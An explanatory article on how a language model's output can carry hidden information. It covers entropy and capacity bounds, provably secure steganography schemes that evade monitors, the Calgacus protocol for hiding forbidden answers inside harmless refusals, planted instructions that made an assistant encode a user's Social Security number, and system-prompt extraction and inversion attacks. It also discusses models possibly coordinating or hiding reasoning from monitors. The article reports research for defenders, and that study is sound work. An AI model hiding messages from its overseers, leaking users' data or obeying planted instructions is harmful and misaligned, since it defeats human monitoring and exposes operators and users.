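# Output length as a channel for leaks, hidden messages and covert coordination in language models

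## How a model's answer can carry more than it says

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do automated assistants that read a person's email or answer a company's customers. Whoever sets up such a service, the operator, often gives the model information that users should not see, such as instructions, passwords or other people's records. The model's answers can leak some of this information. The model may state it outright, but the information can also be encoded in the choice between two synonyms or in the length of the answer, where someone checking the text for secrets would find nothing wrong. Since a long answer has more room for hidden information than a short one, an obvious defence to consider is a length budget, a limit on how much text the model may output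 per response, per user or per day.

### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write text in tokens, units that range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI estimates that an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* calls the set of all tokens available to a model its vocabulary.

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them, a procedure called sampling. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the standard formula for the probability of token *i*:

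pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the token's score and T is a setting called temperature. When T is near zero, the model almost always picks the top-scoring token. Higher values flatten the distribution and make the wording more varied. The random draw comes from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same model, input and seed should produce the same answer, although small differences in hardware and software sometimes change a token.

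The scores depend on everything in the model's context, which usually includes much more than the user's question. The system prompt comes first and contains the operator's instructions, which the user normally cannot see. Retrieved documents, saved memories and earlier turns of the conversation may follow. All of this affects the probability of every token, even when it has nothing to do with the question.

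Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, while working out an answer. OpenAI counts these reasoning tokens as output even though the user does not see them as answer text, so the output for a two-line reply may include pages of reasoning.

A monitor is a person or a second model that reads outputs to catch leaks, hidden messages or misconduct. Some monitors see only the answer, and others also see the reasoning trace. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, point out that the judges in privacy tests conclude that nothing leaked unless the text reveals the secret word for word, in paraphrase or by direct implication, so they miss leaks through length, formatting and style. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, showed that an eavesdropper who cannot read a model's encrypted answers can still classify the topic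 of users' prompts from the sizes and timings of the packets that carry those answers. Security researchers use the term "side channel" for a by-product of a system's operation that lets an observer infer a secret.

### Measuring a leak in bits

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, published in 1948, set out the measures that researchers still use for leaks. The basic one is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a choice. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

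H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, because one yes-or-no answer is enough to report the result. If a model writes "the house is big" half the time and "the house is large" the other half, that choice also has an entropy of one bit. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits if the model writes "big" nine times in ten, and to zero if it always writes "big". For a whole response, entropy measures how much freedom the model had in wording it. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50 percent redundant, taking into account patterns over stretches of up to about eight letters. This means that the structure of the language determines about half of what people write, and they choose the rest freely.

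Entropy alone is not a leak. Suppose the secret is whether a customer is in debt, with both answers equally likely beforehand. A model that picks "big" or "large" by an honest coin toss reveals nothing about the customer, however varied its prose. A model that writes "big" for debtors and "large" for everyone else gives the secret away to any reader who knows the rule. Mutual information captures the difference. It is the number of bits that an observation A reveals, on average, about a secret S:

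I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains after the observer sees A. It is still one bit in the coin-toss case, so the leak is zero, and it is zero under the fixed rule, so the leak is one bit.

Errors reduce the information a channel carries by more than the share of symbols they affect. In Shannon's example, a line transmits 1,000 binary symbols a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. It delivers 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver can't tell which symbols are wrong. By the same arithmetic, a model that followed the big-or-large rule 99 percent of the time would leak 0.919 bits per sentence.

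A channel's capacity is the most bits anyone can send through it reliably, using the best possible code. For a language model, it can be stated per response, per token or per kilobyte. Capacity is an upper limit, and an accidental leak may carry far less.

### Lampson's bill and Simmons's prisoners

Lampson (1973) described this problem long before language models, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He considered a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program and doesn't want the program's owner to see it. Even if the program has no access to files or messages, the owner must still receive a copy of the bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. If the last two digits of the bill are free to vary, they can carry any number from 0 to 99, or about 6.6 bits. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits",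 but that eliminating it would take far stronger measures. The customer also has no way of noticing the leak, because unlike a miscalculation, it generally leaves no evidence.

Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine the bill and leave the service free to refuse the job, as with a purchase order in industry. This does not work well for a chatbot, because an operator who could decide every answer in advance would not need the model. Lampson also suggested a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit the channel's capacity. Length budgets are an example of this second approach.

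The meaning of "covert channel" has changed since 1973. Lampson called the bill a "legitimate" channel and kept the word "covert" for effects that nobody meant to carry information, such as the load a program puts on the computer. Millen describes how later researchers changed these distinctions in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, which extends Lampson's setting to AI agents, treats the bill itself as a covert channel, in the broad sense of a route that carries information although nobody provided or approved it for that purpose. Millen also warns that even a slow leak can matter. At one bit per second, a 512-bit encryption key would leak in under nine minutes.

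Lampson's customer worries about one program and its owner. In 1983, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories formulated the prisoners' problem, which adds a third party who reads the messages. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden carries their messages but reads them and passes on only what looks innocent, so the prisoners have to hide a second message inside the first. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* traces the problem to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors would report, say, the number of missiles but not their location, and each side had to consider what else the other's equipment might secretly transmit.

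Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in innocent-looking content so that an observer does not notice it. The hidden message is the payload, and the ordinary text around it is the cover text. To carry a payload, the open message must leave the sender some choice in how to write or encode it. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons worked with messages that carried extra bits to prove who had sent them. The sender could use some of these bits as a hidden channel without changing the open message, but doing so weakened the proof. Ordinary prose also leaves the sender choices. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) treat a language model's monitor as the warden, the observer who inspects the messages. They classify the choices by whether the signal is in the formatting,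 the wording, or the meaning, such as which facts a summary mentions.

Anderson distinguishes passive wardens, who only watch for forbidden traffic, from active wardens, who alter messages to destroy any hidden content. American postal censors rephrased telegrams for this reason in the Second World War. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" Today a second model, called a paraphraser, can do the censor's job by rewriting a text in different words while keeping its meaning.

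### Three ways in which length matters

Most simply, a longer answer has room to state more of a secret openly. A system prompt of 1,500 words comes to about 2,000 tokens, so an answer limited to 100 tokens could reproduce only about a twentieth of it. The same limit wouldn't prevent the leak of a four-digit PIN, which fits into almost any answer. Such leaks are at least visible, and a monitor that knows the secret can search for it.

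A longer answer can also hide more information in its wording, because each sentence adds more choices between words. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits, so fourteen free choices between words like "big" and "large" would be enough to send one. The answer itself could be about gardening, and a monitor that checks only its content would miss the PIN.

Finally, the length of an answer can itself be a signal. Fairoze and colleagues gave models a single-digit secret and a set of requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, then trained a decoder to guess the digit from response length. The decoder was right in 22.5 percent of trials for GPT-5.4 nano and 68.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 10 percent for blind guessing. How much this channel can carry depends on how many different lengths an observer can tell apart. Making every answer the same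 length would close it, even if the answers were long.

### Who is sending

Leaks of the same size may need quite different defences depending on where they come from. Often the leak is unintended. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, placed a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and told it not to reveal the number. They then asked for ten random even integers and used their own copy of the model to compute how probable each list would have been under each candidate PIN. From about twenty lists per PIN, none of which contained the PIN or a close variant, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly. The channel is inefficient, since twenty lists of truly random numbers would have an entropy of some 2,500 bits, compared with 13.3 for the PIN. When they asked instead for integers from 1 to 10, the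 model gave nearly the same list every time, and their accuracy in telling PINs apart fell to chance.

Stricter instructions to the model reduced this leak but did not stop it. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend keeping credentials out of any context that shapes visible output. This remedy is well suited to accidental leaks, because it doesn't have to counter a deliberate plan.

A manipulated model leaks because an outsider has steered it, sometimes with only a well-chosen question. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), models declined to repeat a fragment of text because it overlapped with a protected code, and the refusal confirmed that the fragment was part of the code. Fairoze and colleagues planted instructions that made a personal assistant encode its user's nine-digit Social Security number in a feature of its replies. With Claude Opus 4.6, they recovered the first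 digit in 97.1 percent of trials, and in 76.5 percent of those successful trials they also recovered the other eight. Direct requests for the number never worked. Operators can best defend against such an attack at the input, by controlling whose text the model treats as instructions.

A leak can also come from a tampered server rather than from the model itself. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the machine that runs the model and interferes with the sampling so that ordinary answers encode the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Their defence repeats the computation on a trusted machine with the same seed and flags tokens that the model should not have produced. They estimate that this would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

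The same check would pass a model with aims of its own, because that model would really have produced every token. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee. Keeping secrets out of the context also helps less, since the hidden message might be something the model worked out for itself or a signal to another copy. There is still little evidence that models do this of their own accord. Anwar and colleagues write of "early signs" and reproduce a passage of strangely worded reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model that may or may not be a code. They propose looking at what happens after somebody reads the text, as well as at the text itself. If a message makes one model perform much better but does not help an equally able model that lacks the key, the message probably contained something the second model could not read.

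## How many bits fit in a response of a given length

In principle, a response of 500 tokens can hold about 8,300 hidden bits, or roughly a kilobyte. If the response has to pass for a normal answer, the limit drops to between about 340 and 800 bits for three small open models that researchers measured in 2026.

### The vocabulary ceiling

The higher figure comes from counting possible responses. If a model's vocabulary has V tokens, there are V choices for the first token, V for the second, and so on, which makes V^L different responses of L tokens. To single out one of them takes

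log₂(V^L) = L × log₂ V

bits. Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, put the vocabulary of a typical large model at about 100,000 tokens. That gives 16.6 bits per token and 8,305 bits for 500 tokens. A single token could therefore carry the 13.3 bits of a four-digit PIN. Allowing shorter responses as well adds practically nothing to the total, because removing one token leaves 100,000 times fewer possibilities.

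No code can exceed this ceiling, since a receiver cannot distinguish more messages than there are possible responses. However, nearly all of these token sequences are gibberish, and a monitor would notice them at once. The vocabulary ceiling is a realistic estimate only where nobody reads the text or where random characters look normal, as in an encoded file.

### The entropy ceiling

Now suppose that the monitor knows how the model usually answers, and that the sender has to produce each possible answer exactly as often as the model normally would. The mutual information between the payload and the answer A cannot exceed H(A), the entropy of the answer, and the need to look normal fixes H(A) at its usual value. For text written one token at a time, this is the sum of the entropies at each step:

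H(A) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | prompt, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured this sum for Llama2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023. For each question, they added up the entropies of the model's predictions over one answer, then averaged the totals. Answers to a varied set of instructions averaged 783 bits of entropy and 1,274 bytes in length, and answers to a set of mathematics questions averaged 521 bits and 807 bytes. Both come to a little over 600 bits per kilobyte, although the mathematics answers are more structured.

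At four characters per token, 1,274 bytes is about 320 tokens, so the model had roughly 2.5 bits of freedom per token. An ordinary answer could therefore carry a 512-bit encryption key, but only if the text arrived unchanged. When the text was paraphrased, the schemes that Roger and Greenblatt tested conveyed no more than about three bits per kilobyte.

Entropy limits how many bits a text can hide, and older schemes fell well short of that limit. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) compares its scheme with seven others. All eight are "provably secure", meaning their designers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test can tell the output from the model's normal text. On Llama 3, Meteor (2021) used 54 percent of the text's entropy and Discop (2023) used 48 percent. These schemes recover the payload one token at a time.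 When several possible messages would lead to the same token, that token does not identify the message, and the scheme wastes some of the token's information.

Pang and Bai avoid most of this waste by having the receiver keep a list of possible messages and narrow it down as tokens arrive. A token that the model gave a probability of one quarter rules out about three quarters of the list, and so conveys two bits. Their scheme used between 98 and 99 percent of the available information on all three models they tried. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, reached 99.98 percent on GPT-2 by a different method. With methods like these, a sender can hide almost as many bits as the entropy ceiling allows.

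| Text | Bits per token | Bits in 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Any sequence from a 100,000-token vocabulary | 16.6 | 8,300 |
| GPT-2, payload (Yan and Murawaki) | 5.93 | 2,970 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat, entropy, estimated from bytes (Roger and Greenblatt) | about 2.5 | about 1,200 |
| Qwen2, payload (Pang and Bai) | 1.60 | 800 |
| Mistral, payload (Pang and Bai) | 0.79 | 400 |
| Llama 3, payload (Pang and Bai) | 0.67 | 340 |

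### Why newer models leave less room

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had room for almost nine times as many hidden bits per token as Llama 3. The comparison is rough, because the experiments used different prompts and GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions. But a difference in this direction makes sense, because a model that predicts text well often puts most of the probability on one token, which lowers the entropy and leaves less room for hidden bits.

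Norelli and Bronstein give the example of a sentence about the Gallic wars that breaks off after "Gaius Julius". Llama 3 8B assigns "Caesar" a probability of more than 95 percent. If the split were 95 percent for "Caesar" and 5 percent for a single alternative, this step would have an entropy of 0.29 bits, compared with two bits for a choice among four equally likely words. The payload per token is an average over many steps, so it falls when more of them are predictable.

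Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this effect in *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping*, where they ran four hiding schemes on two models. Every scheme carried less on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B than on Qwen2.5-7B, with all three collections of secret texts. With news items as the secret, for example, Discop's payload fell from 5.35 to 3.38 percent of the length of the cover text. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to the DeepSeek model's better writing and lower entropy. A model's age is only a rough guide to its capacity, though. Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 have similar numbers of parameters, yet Qwen2 had room for more than twice as many bits per token as either of the others.

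An operator can also reduce the maximum number of bits a response can carry without shortening it. A temperature near zero leaves almost no entropy to exploit. Excluding unlikely tokens has a milder effect. In tests reported in *STEAD* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model called Dream had 7.78 bits of entropy per token when it could choose from its whole vocabulary, and 4.20 bits when it could choose only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90 percent of the probability.

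### The square root law

The entropy ceiling grows roughly in proportion to length, since each token adds entropy. Many senders can't get near it because they can't exactly match the statistics of normal text. Traditional steganography slightly alters an existing cover, such as a photograph. Each alteration leaves a faint statistical trace, and the traces add up.

If a writer chooses between "big" and "large" by tossing a coin, "big" will appear about 50 times in 100 choices, and the count will typically be off by about five. A sender who marks places in the finished text by changing "large" to "big" can make about five changes before the total looks odd. With 400 choices, the count typically varies by about ten, so the sender can make about ten changes. A text four times as long can therefore hide only twice as many changes.

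The general argument uses a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P(x) is the probability of a text x in normal use and Q(x) its probability when the sender is hiding something, the divergence is

D = Σₓ Q(x) ln [Q(x) / P(x)]

D is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A monitor can make two kinds of error, a false alarm and a missed message, and blind guessing gives error rates that add up to 1. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard inequality to show that no test can bring the sum below 1 − √(D/2). A sender willing to accept a risk of ε can therefore keep the sum above 1 − ε by keeping D below 2ε². With ε = 0.1, even the best test has error rates that add up to at least 0.9.

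Suppose the sender alters a fraction r of the n places where the text could vary. At r = 0 the divergence is zero, and it can't go below zero, so its curve is flat at that point. For small r, it therefore grows with the square of r, as cr² per place, where c depends on how unusual the alterations are. If the places are independent, their divergences add up:

D ≈ c × n × r² ≤ 2ε²

So r can be at most ε√(2/(cn)), and the number of altered places, nr, can be at most ε√(2n/c). The number of safe alterations grows with the square root of the length. The share of the text that the sender can alter shrinks as the text gets longer, so a long text can hold fewer hidden bits per word than a short one.

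Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, apply the law to a series of images rather than a single one. A sender whose total payload grows faster than the square root of the number of images will almost certainly be caught eventually. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's answers, so spreading a payload over a hundred short responses doesn't help such a sender if the monitor can examine them together.

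The exact form of the law depends on the setting. If the text reaches the receiver without errors, the positions of the alterations can also carry information, and *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) gives the payload as proportional to √n × log n. Going from 10,000 possible places to 40,000 would then multiply the payload by about 2.3 instead of 2. The cover's content also matters. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) notes that a uniform image is a much less secure hiding place than a highly textured one. In prose, the counterpart of a uniform image would be a passage with only one natural wording.

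Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, advise taking such results "with a pinch of salt", because they do not hold for every realistic model of steganography. They studied a sender on a noisy line with an eavesdropper whose connection is noisier than the receiver's. When everyone knew the exact noise levels, the hidden payload could grow only with √n. When the noise levels were known only to lie within certain ranges, it could grow in proportion to n, because an observer who doesn't know precisely what is normal can't use small deviations as evidence.

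### Why exact sampling escapes the law

The law assumes that hiding a message changes the statistics of the text. If it doesn't, the divergence stays zero however long the text is, so the payload can grow in proportion to length.

Suppose the sender writes the text rather than altering a finished one, and first encrypts the payload so that its bits look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. If the sender writes "big" for each 1 and "large" for each 0, 400 choices carry 400 bits. The number of times "big" appears varies as much as it would if a coin decided each choice, so a monitor can't detect the message by counting the words.

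Barni and colleagues point out that perfect security of this kind requires the sender to know the exact distribution of normal covers. Nobody knows that distribution for photographs, but whoever controls a language model's sampling software can read the exact probability of every possible next token. In a provably secure scheme, the encrypted payload helps determine which token the software draws, but each token still appears with the probability the model gave it, so a monitor can know the normal distribution perfectly and still find nothing. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, such schemes escape the law because the sender has "write-access" to the cover text.

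The match has to be exact, because a fixed divergence of d per token would add up to n × d over n tokens, and a long enough text would expose the sender. Yan and Murawaki give the example of a 16-bit payload, which has 65,536 possible values. If the model gives a token a probability of 65 percent, a simple version of their scheme picks it for 42,599 of these values, slightly more than it should. The error is tiny at first but becomes noticeable in later steps, when fewer values remain. Their full scheme removes it by adding fresh randomness at every step.

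Text with a hidden message may be detectable even if it exactly matches the model's usual output, because the monitor may expect a different kind of text. Yan and Murawaki distinguish the difference between a channel's usual text and the model's text from any further difference the payload adds. Exact sampling removes only the second. On a forum where people write their own posts, a model's prose might stand out whether or not it hid anything. Readers expect a model's prose in a chatbot's answers, so those answers are especially good cover.

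Pang and Bai also trained a detector on examples of normal text and text with a payload. It scored between 50 and 51 percent, about what guessing would give. By their measurements, a 500-token answer from Llama 3 could carry about 340 bits without detection, and a 2,000-token answer about 1,340.

Good results against detectors are weaker evidence that a scheme is undetectable when no proof supports them. Jiang and colleagues' scheme carried about three times as much as the older schemes they compared it with, partly because it used a language model to compress the secret first. Three trained detectors identified its output with 49 to 57 percent accuracy, but the scheme departs from the model's normal probabilities, so a monitor with more text or a better test might detect it.

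All of these capacities assume that the monitor reads the text without changing it. In most language models, one altered word changes all later predictions, which can make the rest of the payload unreadable. Qi and colleagues made their scheme more robust by using a model that fills in several positions at once and by repeating the hidden bits. When a tenth of the words were replaced by synonyms, extraction accuracy stayed above 80 percent. But the scheme's capacity was only 33 to 84 bits per 1,000 tokens, about 1 percent of the entropy. An earlier robust scheme carried 14 bits per 1,000 tokens. At these rates, a 500-token answer would carry 7 to 42 bits, and 42 bits is still enough for three PINs.

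### Hiding a text in another of the same length

Norelli and Bronstein showed that a meaningful text can be hidden inside a completely different one with the same number of tokens. In one example, a recipe for roast boar conceals a political attack on Julius Caesar. Their protocol, Calgacus, runs on a laptop with an eight-billion-parameter model and takes seconds for a message the length of an abstract.

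The result is consistent with the entropy ceiling because the hidden text is predictable. A model needs far fewer than 16.6 bits to specify the next token of an ordinary sentence, so the secret contains much less information than its length suggests. Calgacus makes the cover text roughly as predictable, token by token, as the secret it hides, so a predictable secret produces fluent prose. When Norelli and Bronstein tried to hide a string of 32 random-looking characters, the recipe used as cover text turned into nonsense.

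Norelli and Bronstein tested the protocol on 85-token texts. They used Llama 3 8B to estimate the probability of 1,000 real Reddit posts. They then chose three posts, one of average probability and one near each end of the range, and hid each in 100 different cover texts. The covers' probabilities fell within the range of the real posts, so no cover was implausible on its own. On average, however, the covers were less probable than the posts they hid. Another model, Phi-3, showed the same pattern.

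Calgacus gains capacity by not sampling from the model's distribution. After "Gaius Julius", the cover text should almost always continue with "Caesar", but if the secret has a surprising word at that position, the cover must have one too. Such surprises are common, because in a news article of 1,300 tokens, Llama 3's first choice matched the actual next token only about 40 percent of the time. Exact sampling would guarantee that the cover text is statistically indistinguishable from the model's ordinary output. Calgacus gives up that guarantee, so a monitor should find it easier to detect as the text gets longer.

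Norelli and Bronstein also describe how a company could use the protocol to give users forbidden answers while appearing to run a safe chatbot. The company would hide an unrestricted model's output inside a harmless reply, and users would extract it on their own computers. They demonstrated this with a question about tampering with a gas meter, where a monitor that checked only the visible reply would find a proper refusal.

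Stinebrickner, Mantzaris and Ghantous (2026), in *Semantic Length Limits in LLM Based Steganography*, examined how long the hidden text can be before the Calgacus protocol breaks down. They ran 2,600 trials with texts of 10 to 500 tokens in ten scenarios, each with its own secret prompt and opening words. Calgacus broke down at 20 tokens in the worst scenario and at 450 in the best. It lasted longest in scenarios where the tokens were, on average, among the model's 25 most likely candidates. This variation suggests that no single length limit would stop the protocol. A limit of 100 tokens would make little difference in a scenario that fails at 20, and it would still allow a 100-token secret in the best one.

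Stinebrickner and colleagues conclude that a well-chosen prompt allows messages 20 times longer "than theoretical constraints suggest". This finding concerns how long the cover text stays coherent. It does not mean that Calgacus exceeds the vocabulary ceiling, since a 450-token text can always be matched one-to-one with another of the same length.

### What sender and receiver must share

These capacities apply to a sender and receiver who have prepared in advance. Pang and Bai assume that both hold the same secret key and can compute the model's full next-token distribution for any preceding text. The monitor may know the model and the hiding scheme, but not the key. Qi and colleagues likewise require both sides to use the same model, prompt, key and sampling settings. In Calgacus, the secret prompt serves as the key, and even a slightly different version of the model would make the message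 unreadable.

These conditions can be hard to meet. Norelli and Bronstein warn that different graphics processors can produce slightly different scores from the same model. The receiver also has to split the text into the same tokens as the sender, but the same string can often be split in several ways. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by having the program pass the tokens directly from sender to receiver, which would not be possible with text copied from a chat window. An outsider who receives a chatbot's answer would also need the hidden system prompt to compute the same probabilities.

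Some of these requirements are becoming less strict. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes a scheme that does not need the model's scores. The sender hides the payload by choosing among several complete samples, which requires only the access that any paying customer has. The survey calls the scheme's capacity competitive and its security provable.

All the schemes also rely on software outside the model to choose the tokens or samples. A model hiding a message by itself would have to do so through its predictions, without control over the random draw that follows.

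## System prompts: leaks in one answer and leaks spread over many

A system prompt can leak without any hiding scheme. The prompt is in the model's context, so a user who finds the right request can get the model to copy it into an answer. Researchers call this prompt extraction. A competitor could use the copy to clone the service, and an attacker could search it for the conditions under which the model relaxes its rules. Some extraction methods obtain the exact wording, while others reconstruct the instructions from answers that never quote them.

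### Copying the prompt

A verbatim copy of a system prompt has to be as long as the prompt itself. In January 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (*Just Ask*, 2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to show its system prompt and received 6,973 tokens, or roughly 5,200 words. Claude Code's subagents, the helper models to which it hands parts of its work, refused the same request at first but complied when Claude Code tried other ways of asking.

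Claude Opus 4.5, the model that ran Claude Code at the time, can write up to 64,000 tokens in one answer, about nine times the length of the Claude Code prompt. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, can write 16,384. Both limits leave room for a full copy of the prompt, but an operator can set a lower one. Copying the prompt would take at least seven answers with a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer, 28 with a limit of 256, and 70 with a limit of 100.

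Shorter answers also give the model more chances to refuse. Suppose it refuses half of all requests for a passage, independently each time, and the attacker repeats each request until it works. Copying the system prompt in 28 pieces then takes 56 requests on average. The refusals slow the attack, but it fails only if the operator stops users who keep trying.

Zheng and colleagues also had an automated agent question 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts for each. By their count, it succeeded with every model. A single request was enough for 33 of them, while the other eight needed a conversation, one of which took 11 turns. But most of the recoveries were far from copies, and only Grok, xAI's model, produced actual prompt text. Another 29 percent of the recoveries included specific rules and priorities, and 68 percent contained little more than the model's identity and general guidelines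 about being helpful and harmless.

An extraction counted as successful if repeated attempts and different ways of asking produced similar descriptions. A model might describe general guidelines consistently because it learned them in training, whether or not a system prompt contained them. Consistent answers can also be wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one no matter how the agent asked.

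Comparisons with a known text are better evidence. xAI has published Grok's system prompt, and the recovered version had a similarity of 0.89 to it. This score compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues also compared their result for one of Claude Code's subagents with text that others had recovered from the program's files, and the similarity was 0.94.

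More attempts did not always reveal more of the prompt. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known system prompt, an agent that made plain requests reached a similarity of 0.80 after three attempts and did not improve by the tenth. An agent that chose its approach based on earlier results improved from 0.76 to 0.89.

Telling the model to keep its prompt secret offered little protection. Across four models, a simple instruction lowered the average similarity from 0.72 to 0.68, and a longer instruction that described the known types of attack lowered it to 0.59.

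### Filters for copied text

An operator knows its own system prompt, so a program can compare every answer with it before the user sees anything. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested a filter that withheld any answer sharing a run of five words with the prompt. The filter stopped simple attacks, which produced plain copies, but not attacks that asked for the prompt in an altered form that the attacker could later convert back to the original.

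A French translation, for example, can convey every instruction in an English prompt without sharing any run of five words with it. A stricter filter would not solve this problem, because a translation may not share even two consecutive words with the original. A filter strict enough to react to phrases like "if the user" would also block a lot of normal text, since they appear in many innocent answers. It would still miss most of what Zheng and colleagues recovered, because the models described their instructions instead of quoting them.

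Some defences don't rely on matching words. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe PromptKeeper, which tests how likely a response is. If the test suggests a leak, PromptKeeper generates a new response using a dummy prompt instead of the real one. In principle, the test can catch a translation as well as a copy, because both depend heavily on the prompt.

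### Longer prompts and partial views

Long prompts were hardly safer than short ones in tests by Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito. The correlation between a prompt's length and the share of it that leaked was −0.07, so length would explain about half a percent of the variation in a straight-line fit. Their prompts were mostly user instructions and short role descriptions, so the result may not extend to prompts of several thousand tokens.

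Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?* that whole prompts became harder to recover as they grew longer, while fragments became easier. Arithmetic shows how both can be true. If a model copies each token correctly with a probability of 99.9 percent, a copy of 100 tokens is perfect about 90 percent of the time, but a copy of 4,000 tokens is perfect less than 2 percent of the time. Suppose also that each 100-token passage has a 5 percent chance of leaking. A prompt with one such passage leaks something 5 percent of the time, and a prompt with forty leaks something 87 percent of the time. A longer prompt may therefore be safer for an operator who wants to prevent cloning, but the extra length doesn't help one who has put a password in it.

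Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, varied both the prompt and the amount of output the attacker could see. They assembled 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity, averaging about 100, 250, 500, 600 and more than 4,000 tokens, and ran a simple extraction attack against GPT-4o. Recovery declined from each level to the next on all five measures. Prompt length alone can't explain the decline, because the fourth level added defences against extraction and the fifth consisted of real commercial prompts, whereas the first three were synthetic.

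In the visibility test, GPT-4o had to write its reasoning, a record of its tool calls and a final answer, and a script deleted everything except the final answer. Recovery fell again, most clearly when measured by similarity of meaning. This is the closest existing test of a length cap, since the attacker received less text per query. But the script removed particular kinds of text and did not limit the length of the final answer, so the answer could in principle still contain the whole prompt.

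Li and colleagues then tried a stronger attack of their own, which recovers the prompt section by section and uses each result to plan the next query. They measured success by the share of structural keywords recovered, such as the names of tools, roles and constraints. On the 150 chatbot prompts, direct requests recovered 17 percent of these keywords and the stronger attack recovered 31 percent.

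They also attacked six agents that operate phones, browsers or computers, where the attacker could read only what the agent typed into a web page. Direct requests recovered no keywords from any agent, while the stronger attack recovered between 4 and 77 percent, depending on the agent. It did worst against SeeAct, a web agent whose prompt contains very long tool descriptions. Restricting what the attacker could read therefore worked against direct requests, but much less well against an attacker who could adapt.

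An incomplete copy of a system prompt can still be useful. Li and colleagues got GPT-4o to obey a planted instruction 13 percent of the time without an extracted prompt and 77 percent of the time with the one their attack had recovered. This comparison probably overstates the benefit, because they also worded the instruction differently in the two cases. Even with a prompt from a reconstruction method that had recovered only 0.3 percent of the keywords, they succeeded 41 percent of the time.

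### Inferring the prompt from ordinary answers

A system prompt is meant to influence the model's answers, so ordinary answers contain evidence about it. If a travel assistant recommends trains in every reply, its instructions probably mention trains. Prompt inversion reconstructs the prompt from such evidence. The user can ask normal questions and the answers need not quote the prompt, so filters for suspicious requests or copied text have little to detect.

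A single answer is often ambiguous. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the questions "3-1" and "1+1", which both lead to the answer "2". Longer answers have a different problem, because the model adds details that weren't in the prompt. In *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024), GPT-3.5 guessed a prompt from one list of start-up ideas, and the guess included "customer service" and "cybersecurity", which came only from the answer. With five answers to the same prompt, GPT-3.5 could compare them and left out the details that varied.

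In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained a small language model on pairs of prompts and answers to produce a likely prompt from new answers. They used 64 answers per prompt. In one test, they limited each answer from Llama-2 Chat to 64 tokens, so the small model received at most 4,096 tokens per prompt. It recovered 21 percent of user prompts exactly. Increasing the number of answers to 256 brought almost no improvement.

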